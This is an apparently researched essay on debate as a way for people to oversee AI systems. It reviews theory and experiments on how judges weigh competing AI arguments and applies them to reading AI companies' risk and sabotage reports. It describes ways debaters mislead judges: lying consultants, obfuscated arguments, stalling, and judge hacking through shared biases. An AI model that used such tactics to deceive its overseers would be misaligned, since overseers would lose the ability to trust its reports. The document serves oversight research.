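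*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this problem for a smaller class of questions. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. One debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, given enough time. The other points to a step that they think is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Suppose an AI model drafts a long contract in which one misplaced comma could cost millions. A person would have to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

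Writing everything out also prevents obfuscation, because Bob can go through every step instead of guessing which half of the argument to challenge. But somebody has to produce the full version, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version a person could check might be too long to write, even if the AI model's own reasoning is quite short. Barnes and Christiano think that human experts, too, can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Experts rely on concepts and instincts that they have built up through experience, and much expert opinion about AI risk is presumably like this.

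The judge has little to do in a doubly-efficient debate, but a great deal depends on each judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) allow for judges who answer unpredictably, and organisers can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. However, their mathematics assumes that each answer is an independent draw, and repeating the debate won't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

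### A rational judge who runs out of time

Even a judge who never makes a mistake can reach the wrong conclusion. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show this with a model most of whose assumptions favour the truth. The debaters know every fact and never lie about one, because the judge could check and penalise them. They take turns revealing facts, and the judge draws the right inference from each. But the judge will hear only *N* facts from each side.

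The debaters answer with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event, and each wants to be closer to what the judge finally believes. If the judge's final belief is *f*, Alice's answer is *a* and Bob's is *b*, Alice's score is

|*f* − *b*| − |*f* − *a*|.

Kovařík and Carey prove that the truth wins if the question depends on no more than *N* facts, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. If it depends on more, the truth can lose.

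Suppose an alarm sounds when an odd number of six switches are on. Each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each debater can reveal five facts. The alarm is sounding, and Alice says so. She reveals five of the switches, but the judge still can't tell whether the alarm is sounding, because that depends on the sixth. Bob has answered "50%" and spends his turns on something irrelevant. The judge puts the probability at 50%, so Bob wins without having said anything false. Kovařík and Carey note that debaters have an incentive to stall in this way.

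A longer debate would solve this, and so would a judge who could ask about the sixth switch. Kovařík and Carey mention a judge who asks questions as a possible extension of their model. Asking questions works as long as the judge knows what to ask and there aren't too many facts.

The judge in this model also learns nothing from what a debater fails to say. Suppose an AI system has 100 safeguards, each with an independent 99% chance of working, and all of them do work. After hearing that ten of them work, the judge puts the chance that the other ninety all work at only 40%. In practice, a judge would be more confident, because Bob wants to win and hasn't named a broken safeguard. But Bob's silence is good evidence only if he would have found a broken safeguard if there were one, and he wouldn't have if the argument were obfuscated.

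### Mistakes that judges share

Real judges also make mistakes. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the reasons people misjudge AI systems. Winning a debate by exploiting such errors is called judge hacking. It seems to work to some extent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases (2026)*, judges who chose to explain their decisions sided 62% of the time with a debater who used a biased argument.

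Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for debate rules that would still work if judges were wrong about an unknown small share, ε, of questions. He proposes letting the critic, Bob, overrule the judge on at most a share ε of questions. Bob commits before the debate to a rule for when he will do this, and whenever the rule applies, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If Alice, the other debater, still wins, her argument didn't depend on the judge being right about any particular small set of questions.

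Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving borrows an idea from cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of Bob at the start and ask it, for each question, whether to overrule the judge. They restore the copy to its original state each time so that it can't change its approach as the debate goes on. They also test it on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule the judge too often.

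The value of ε, the share of questions a judge gets wrong, depends on which questions are counted. A judge might be right about 99% of the questions that people normally face. But debaters choose where the debate goes, and a debater who has learned to win might steer every debate into the other 1%. Irving points this out himself. The alternative is to count errors among the questions that trained debaters actually put to judges. The organisers can see these questions, but they still have to assume that the judges get nearly all of them right.

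Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε when the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could give better answers to compare with. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". Another objection in the comments was that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few judgments that matter for the question at hand. Alice would then lose even if she were right, unless she could prove her case without those judgments. Irving's rules might therefore protect a judge from false claims, but could also make many true claims impossible to establish.

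### Whether a jury would help

Another remedy is to use more than one judge. This corrects individual mistakes, but it makes the verdict less reliable when most judges are likely to make the same mistake. If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of each other, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if an argument exploits a fallacy that fools 60% of people, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, by the same arithmetic.

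According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) predicts that larger juries won't help if the jurors share a bias. It asks whether diverse juries would do better, whether jurors should deliberate, how much weight to give to confidence, and whether to mix people with AI models. It also stresses that the important measure is a jury's performance on the worst claim a debater could steer it towards, because a good average could hide one fallacy that works every time.

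Adding more AI judges to a jury can improve its accuracy very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one copy of a small model to five raised accuracy on one test only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes. Models from different developers also made correlated errors when they all had the same instructions. A jury's diversity helps only if different arguments fool different members. Choosing people from different professions or countries may not help if they all find the same story persuasive.

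### Where claims about AI risk are most exposed

The amount of computation required probably matters least in disputes between people about AI risk. Someone defending a company's risk report doesn't need to simulate an exponentially long calculation. The harder task is to write out the argument in steps that other people can check.

Obfuscation is more serious because it doesn't require dishonesty. An analyst can sincerely make a long argument that contains an error, and a critic can feel that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say why. Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, and a proof at least has steps that are definitely right or wrong. A risk report, by contrast, may depend on a claim such as "training gave the model no reason to sabotage research". Even if a debate narrows the dispute to that claim, the judge may be no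 more able to settle it than the original question.

How much small doubts weaken an argument depends on whether it needs all of its parts or only one. Suppose a company says that monitoring, access limits and human review would each be enough to prevent a disaster. If there is a 5% doubt about each, the doubt about the conclusion is at most 5%, even if one cause could defeat all three. If the company's argument instead has ten steps and needs every one of them, 5% doubts about each step can add up to 50%. The same is true of a prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe through ten necessary steps.

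If a debate rejects fragile arguments, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. A company that has to prove its model is safe must wait or find better evidence if its argument is fragile. But if critics have to prove that the model is dangerous, a correct warning can fail because the argument for it is fragile, and the company releases the model. Regulators would have to assign the burden of proof before the debate starts.

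Shared errors among judges may be the hardest problem to fix, and good human input is one of the conditions that Buhl and colleagues set for their safety case. Irving says "people love to be optimistic" that a new safety scheme will work, a bias that might not show up when researchers test judges on questions with known answers. This could matter because many organisations plan to have AI systems do safety research, with people overseeing them through methods such as debate. A judge could be excellent at physics and still give too much credit to a plan that promises to make AI safe.

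## Whether debate helps a judge who can already see the evidence

A debate can help a judge by bringing out evidence the judge hasn't seen, or by helping the judge check reasoning about evidence already in view. Someone judging an AI company's risk report needs both kinds of help. Experiments since 2022 have mostly found that debate is good at bringing out hidden evidence, but their results are much less consistent when the judge can see everything the debaters can.

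### Short debates about long stories

Two early experiments with people found no benefit from debate. Both used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters and supported it with up to three short excerpts. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and it was five times larger if that answer was wrong. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and both sides' arguments and excerpts.

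To find out which part of the material helped, Parrish and colleagues sometimes showed the judges only the story, sometimes the story with the excerpts, and sometimes the arguments as well. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers, and careful readers had judged it the best decoy. On these questions, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. So the excerpts probably helped people find the right part of the story, and the arguments added nothing. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

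The two sides in that experiment never replied to each other, which might explain the result. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore paid ten professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also picked the best 16 judges from a pilot and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. With the story and the excerpts, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The researchers then changed the scoring to favor abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, and judges were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments. The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either scoring rule.

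The arguments weren't obviously bad. Two raters gave a sample of them more than 7 out of 10 on average, and scored the arguments for correct answers higher than those for incorrect answers. But these judges could also look at the story themselves for a few minutes, much like someone who has an afternoon to spend on a published risk report.

### When the judge can't open the book

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely and recruited better debaters, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies. This was the first clear success for debate on a realistic task, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). Because both changes were made at once, a comparison with the 2022 experiments can't show which mattered more.

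Dishonest human advisers in the consultancies fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that went wrong, the judge had failed to extract a key piece of evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence.

On average, the judge saw less of the story in a debate (3.5%) than in a consultancy (5.8%). But the opponent in a debate added the passage that a dishonest adviser would have left out. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent doesn't refute it, and that debaters can therefore rely less on quotations.

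When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful evidence, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It also lied so unconvincingly that judges in consultancies were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

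A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

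| Judge | Accuracy with the question alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. On a larger set of questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between a judge with no story and a judge with all of it. The human judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

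Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, which is the finding the paper's title refers to. They rated debaters the way chess players are rated, so that a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Each debater had one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it had the right answer. But when the judge heard from only one adviser, a more persuasive adviser made the judge *less* accurate.

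A smaller test, also by Khan and colleagues, casts some doubt on this apparent evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both, and the AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Letting debaters explain themselves in their own words helped the liar more than the honest debater. The people in the first Parrish experiment also did best with excerpts and no arguments, though the pattern was weaker. So when the evidence is hidden, much of the benefit of a debate seems to come from having two opponents choose what the judge sees. Khan and colleagues add that the quotations have to be verifiable, since a liar could otherwise invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

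### Nine tasks, with and without hidden evidence

If debate helped only by selecting evidence, it wouldn't help a judge who already had all of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters could. In the other six, the judge could see everything. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions, and the sixth used images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

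Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Its advantage over direct judging depended on whether the judge lacked information. When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than without one. But every judge did better still when it could read the article.

On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the two judges of middling strength, are the fairest test. If so, debate has a small benefit or none. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from any debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger debater to learn from.

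They also found less support for the idea that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. Debaters assigned the right answer always had an advantage, but on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, that advantage didn't clearly grow as the debaters got better.

Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic, partly because developers train AI models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates, so some practice at judging might improve the results. This is plausible but needs testing, and the models' lack of practice wouldn't explain why people in the Parrish experiments also gained nothing from arguments.

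### An adviser who doesn't have to lie

Several of the encouraging results so far compare debate with assigned consultancy, in which the adviser must argue for an assigned answer that is right half the time. A judge who believes everything the adviser says will therefore be right only 50% of the time, however knowledgeable the adviser is. If Gemini 1.5 Pro were the adviser and could choose which answer to argue for, the same judge would be right on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, because that is how often the model picked the right answer. Kenton and colleagues accept that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

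Fabien Roger proposed this arrangement, open consultancy, in a March 2024 post on the Alignment Forum. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had already used something similar in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who could question an unreliable AI assistant by chat did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. A single adviser who usually tells the truth can evidently be quite useful.

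Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and an opponent has to argue for the other. Open debate had no advantage in overall accuracy. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy on the tasks with a hidden article. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about as accurate with either method, and the weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

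But the judges made different mistakes. In open consultancy, they agreed with the adviser about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were a bit more likely to reject a correct answer and much more likely to notice a wrong one. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a company makes 100 claims, 84 of them true, and readers accept them at rates invented for this example. A reader who hears only from the company accepts 90% of the claims, true or false, and is right about 77 of them. A reader who also hears from an opponent accepts 85% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, and is right about 78. The totals are nearly equal, but the number of false claims accepted falls from about 14 to about 10. If the claims are about whether a model is safe to release, accepting four fewer false ones matters more than making the company defend a few true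 ones again.

People seem to have the same weakness with a lone adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. When people were initially unsure, the models were equally persuasive on both. False claims were relatively less persuasive only when the listener was already confident of the truth. Most readers of a risk report have no settled view about, say, whether a test for sabotage would have caught a model that was trying to hide, so they can't count on finding false claims less convincing than true ones.

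### Adding a critic to visible evidence

In May 2026, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal published the most direct test so far of whether debate helps a judge check reasoning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge sees the whole problem and a proposed solution, and decides whether the solution is right. The proposer, a model, writes and defends the solution, and the critic, a copy of the same model, is free to agree or disagree. Neither has to argue against its own assessment. The comparison is open consultancy, where the judge sees the same solution and defence but there is no critic.

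The researchers used two kinds of problem that software can mark. One was a set of 976 competitive programming problems, in which a solution must pass hidden tests. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 visual puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The debaters were always better than the judge at solving the problems, slightly better in programming and much better on the puzzles. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%.

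They measured the judges by *macro-F1* because accuracy can be misleading when most solutions are right. For each type of solution, right or wrong,

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *m* + *f*),

where *h* is the number the judge identified correctly, *m* the number it missed, and *f* the number it put in that group by mistake. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose that 70 solutions out of 100 are right and the judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge who approves 60 of the 70 right solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.76. In this example ten more correct verdicts raise macro-F1 by 35 points, so a gain in macro-F1 shouldn't be read as the same gain in accuracy.

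The table gives the gain from adding a critic, in macro-F1 points out of 100, with its 95% confidence interval. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself, based on a review of the judges' written explanations.

| Debater, with its judge | Problems | Gain over open consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
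| Opus 4.6, with Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, with gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped clearly in three pairings and made no detectable difference in two. Where it helped, the judge mainly got better at recognising wrong solutions. F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong solutions and by only 4 to 7 for right ones. This agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found in open debate. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. When it judged a solution alone, it tended to reject correct answers to puzzles it couldn't solve, and the critic's opening speech mostly persuaded it to accept them.

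In preliminary runs on the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues used two proposers, each defending its own solution, which gave the judge more to read. This made no clear difference with the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

### When a critic is any use

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Checking a solution was easier than finding one for the debaters in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so that alone can't explain the gains.

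*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a less technical account of the work, gives two programming examples that show the difference. In one, a program must build a tree, a branching diagram with a single root, whose "subtree sizes" add up to a given total *s*. A point's subtree size is the number of points at or below it. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*, the number of points. On its own, the judge tried the sample cases, drew up a table of checks and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the total can never be less than 2*n* − 1, because even in the flattest tree the root counts all *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 points counts itself. With three points the smallest total is 5, so a request for 3 is impossible, but the program wouldn't reject it. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

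In the other example, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge then made a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and rejected the objection with high confidence. The judge could have confirmed that the critic was right by checking the code, but it never did.

In the three successful pairings, a judge that heard the critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a judge that simply copied the critic would have done about as well. The critic was free to give its own assessment, unlike the liars in the story experiments, who had to argue against a solution they knew was right. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker judge can benefit from a competent critic with no assigned reason to mislead. This is limited evidence about debate, because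 a judge that already knows the critic is better informed and honest has little need for one.

Debate also helps less when the judge does well without it. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.84 in debate, so the advantage of debate fell from 14 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge shorter instructions also improved consultancy, which cut the advantage to 7.3 points. The longer instructions had told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, which made it reject too many correct solutions. Debate seems to raise weak judges to a level that better judges nearly reach without it.

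Elasky and colleagues warn against reading too much into five pairings, and they call their condition a hypothesis that fits these results rather than an established law. In both failures the critic had no real advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would make debate fail. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so general ability might explain the whole pattern. All the problems had answers that software could mark, which won't be true of the research plans and long projects they ultimately care about.

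### Whether replies add anything

Elasky and colleagues also tried stopping debates after the critic's opening speech. In the successful pairings, this worked as well as a full debate, and the two versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. They conclude that labeling answers may require only an answer, one independent critique and a judge. They leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

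Other experiments also found little or no benefit from more rounds of debate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds, but a strong AI judge did no better and weaker ones got worse after two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. Its comparison with double consultancy, where the judge reads a case for each answer but no replies, shows at most a modest benefit from rebuttal. On easy questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time after a debate and 82.2% after a double consultancy. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7% and 62.0%.

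The human debates of Michael and colleagues are the main evidence on the other side. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could expose a lie in the other's opening. Skilled people may use replies better than the AI models in these experiments did.

These results don't fit well with the original theory, in which debate helps the judge mainly through replies. In the example about prime numbers, the critic needed ten rounds to lead the judge to the one wrong number. The problems in these experiments rarely required such a long exchange, since a single counterexample could settle a programming problem and a single quotation could settle many questions about a story. So the experiments give reasonable support for letting judges hear from a critic. They provide very little evidence about whether a judge can follow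 a dispute through many levels to one decisive step, which is what Irving and colleagues thought would make debate so powerful.

### What a reader of a risk report can expect

The story experiments suggest that a debate would help most when a dispute depends on material the reader can't see, such as the five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report. But the debaters would have to be able to quote that material. A critic who had read the passages but could only describe them would be giving the reader arguments without quotations, and Khan and colleagues' AI judge did worst with those. Publishing the passages might help more than debating them, since the judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did best when they could read the article. Those articles were much shorter than a 186-page report, though, and few readers would finish a report that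 long.

Parrish and colleagues' results suggest that, for the published parts of a report, a pair of short essays, one for the company and one against, would help a reader less than a list of the relevant pages. If the essays have any effect, it may be to make an undecided reader more confident but no more accurate.

Whether a debate helps with the technical reasoning probably depends on what the critic gives the reader to check. For example, anyone who sees the questions and replies in Anthropic's staff survey can confirm METR's objections to it. METR probably also meets the other half of the condition that Elasky and colleagues propose, because it is better than most readers at spotting errors in such a report. But if the dispute is about whether training gave the model a reason to sabotage research, a board member can't work through a small case to find out. They can only decide whom to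 believe, and may end up like the judge that wrote a special rule into a program that didn't have one.

Showing that an argument is bad also doesn't show that its conclusion is false. In pilot debates about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues often found that models reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, so exposing those steps didn't help the judge decide whether the answer was right. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR similarly found the evidence inadequate but the conclusion probably correct. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe would need to ask the debaters that directly, not only whether the company has made its case.

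Elasky and colleagues recommend that anyone who plans to use debate first try it on a small set of questions with known answers, to see whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A regulator could do this with factual statements from old risk reports, or with errors planted in a copy of a new one. It couldn't do the same for the claim that overall risk is very low, and would have to assume that a critic who is good at finding planted errors is also good at judging that claim.

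## Whether debate saves the judge's time and attention

A debate that doesn't make the judge more accurate could still be worthwhile if it helps the judge reach a verdict sooner. At two minutes a page, Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 takes about six hours to read, and checking it would take far longer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, people checked about 25 single sentences written by an AI model per hour and were right only 75% of the time. If a page of the risk report has 20 sentences, one person would need almost 150 hours to check the report at that pace, or nearly four working weeks.

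So the judge has to leave most of the report unchecked. In a debate, the two sides decide which parts are worth checking.

### How little a judge could get away with reading

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out the theoretical minimum a judge must read. They consider a yes-or-no question whose answer is a function *f* of *n* bits of data. The question's *debate query complexity*, DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the data and the debate transcript together, for the honest debater to be able to win every time.

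Suppose a company runs eight safety tests on a model and the sixth one fails. Alice claims that none failed, and Bob claims that at least one did. Alice must write down whether each pair of tests contains a failure, then whether each half does, then whether the full set does, which makes seven lines. She writes "no failures" on the last line. Since test 6 failed, at least one of her lines must contradict the two entries just below it. Say she admits that tests 5 and 6 include a failure, but writes that the second half has none. Bob gives the number of that line, which takes three bits. The judge reads the line and the two entries below it, sees the contradiction, and rules for Bob after reading six bits in total. If every test had passed, Alice could have filled in every line truthfully, and Bob would have had no contradiction to point to.

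Six bits instead of eight is hardly a saving, but doubling the number of tests adds only one bit. In general,

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3,

where *s* is the number of simple steps in the calculation. With 1,024 tests, the judge reads 13 bits. In the debate about prime numbers, the judge had to follow Alice and Bob through ten rounds. Here Alice writes everything down first and Bob goes straight to the error.

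The main theorem extends this to much harder questions:

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}.

PSPACE is the large class of problems that Irving and colleagues showed a debate could settle. The "/poly" means that the judge also gets notes of reasonable length, which can depend on the amount of data but not on its content. O(log *n*) means at most some fixed multiple of log *n*. Together, these mean that a judge who reads very little of a debate can settle any question that a debate of reasonable length can settle, but nothing harder. In the proof, Alice writes out, step by step, how the judge would reason about the debate, Bob points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

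For a million bits of data, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge needs to read only around 20 bits. That is the minimum, up to a constant factor, for a question that depends on all the data. The constant factor can matter. If the judge's full reasoning would take *n*³ steps, where *n* is the number of bits of data, the formula allows up to 63 bits, which is still a tiny fraction of a million. Spot checks can't do much better, because a judge who picks bits at random and is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂(*n*) − 3 bits, or about 17.

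The count leaves out most of what makes a risk report hard to judge. It doesn't include Alice's work in writing 1,023 lines about the 1,024 tests. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that an honest Bob always finds the bad line. With limited computing power, he might miss it in an obfuscated argument. Finally, the count assumes that everyone knows in advance how each line bears on the conclusion, which a company's risk report doesn't set out.

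The count also leaves out the effort of understanding each bit. Ten of the 13 bits in the larger example are a line number, so the judge has to understand only three entries, but an entry could be anything, including the claim about early warning that METR lacked the expertise to examine closely. That claim would still count as a single bit in the theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real AI models would be anywhere near this efficient.

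### Letting advocates choose the passages

An older experiment tested a simpler idea, in which the advocates don't argue and only choose what the judge reads. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, used passages from English exams for Chinese students, each with a multiple-choice question. They gave every possible answer its own software advocate. Each advocate tried every sentence in the passage on a judge model and picked the one that most raised the model's confidence in the advocate's answer. People then answered the questions from the chosen sentences alone, about 3 of 18 sentences for articles and 2 of 12 for dialogues.

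| What people read | Accuracy on articles | Accuracy on dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| Sentences from competing advocates, best version | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Sentences from competing advocates, average of eight versions | 69.8% | 77.8% |
| Sentences most similar to the question, better of two methods | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| First few sentences | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Question and answers only | 52.5% | 43.3% |

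Perez and colleagues point out that people who read about 20% of the text kept about 90% of their accuracy. For someone short of time, the time saved is worth the lost accuracy. But most of the benefit comes from choosing relevant sentences, and it seems to matter little whether the chooser has a side. A neutral search for sentences that resemble the question did about as well as the average set of advocates. The best advocates did a few points better, but some of that is probably luck, because they were the best of eight versions on only 100 questions per dataset.

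Perez and colleagues also found that advocates had an easier time supporting right answers. When people saw only one sentence from an article, chosen by one of the better advocates, they picked that advocate's answer 74.6% of the time if it was right and 31.1% if it was wrong. Most of that gap existed without the advocates, since people who saw no sentence picked the right answer 52.5% of the time and any given wrong one 15.8%. The advocate's sentence added 22 percentage points to a right answer and 15 to a wrong one, nearly doubling the wrong answer's share. A well-chosen, accurate quotation can therefore make a false claim much more convincing when nobody chooses one for the other side.

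Sentences picked to convince one model usually convinced other models and people too. But some advocates tested sentences directly on the judge model, and Perez and colleagues think these advocates sometimes found one that swayed the model for no reason a person would accept. Advocates that had only learned to predict the judge's reactions did better with people on the articles. An AI company that used a model to pick the most persuasive pages of its report for a regulator could run into the same problem.

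The most relevant result for an overloaded judge comes from Perez and colleagues, who trained a model only on short passages and tested it on passages about three times as long. It answered 44.1% of questions correctly with the whole passage, 44.7% with random sentences, and up to 50.2% with sentences the advocates selected. Selection therefore helped a reader that couldn't cope with the length, but made readers who could cope less accurate. People can cope with 18 sentences, but a board member with 186 pages may be more like the model, though exam passages are weak evidence for this.

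### Showing the passages without the verdict

Whoever chooses the passages must also decide what to show with them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) raises the concern that a persuasive explanation might lead people to defer to an AI assistant every time, which would defeat the purpose of having a person check. Jain and colleagues tested this. Their assistant broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. They divided people into ten groups, gave one group no help, and showed the others different parts of the assistant's work. The main comparison used the 280 sentences the assistant was least sure about. It was right on only 60.5% of these, less often than people working alone.

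Only the display that showed search results and quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, improved overall accuracy. People who saw it were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. They did better than people without help when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the assistant was right, at about 85%. But they did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

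One group saw a kind of debate, in which one full write-up argued that the sentence was accurate and another, shown beside it, argued that it wasn't. A single write-up of this kind had led people to trust the assistant too much, and adding the opposing one removed that problem but also the benefit. The debate group did no better than the group with no help, and significantly worse than the group that saw only evidence. This version of debate failed as a way to save attention, though Jain and colleagues note that their model had no training in arguing both sides. They also note that the debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have ignored it.

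These results seem to conflict with those of Elasky and colleagues, whose AI judges gained a lot from reading a single critique that included a verdict. But those critics were better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions, while Jain and colleagues' assistant was worse than the people it was helping. A verdict is useful to readers who know less than its source, and readers of a risk report often can't tell whether they do. Quotations that readers can check are safer to show, at least to novices. After several rounds of practice, people working alone had become more accurate, the evidence no longer helped them, and the full write-up with verdict and confidence now made them worse.

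Jain and colleagues saved the most attention by limiting which sentences people had to check. They let the assistant decide the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was highest, and had people with quotations decide the other 280, or 15% of the total. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. The 91.3% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, and some of the people had already had practice.

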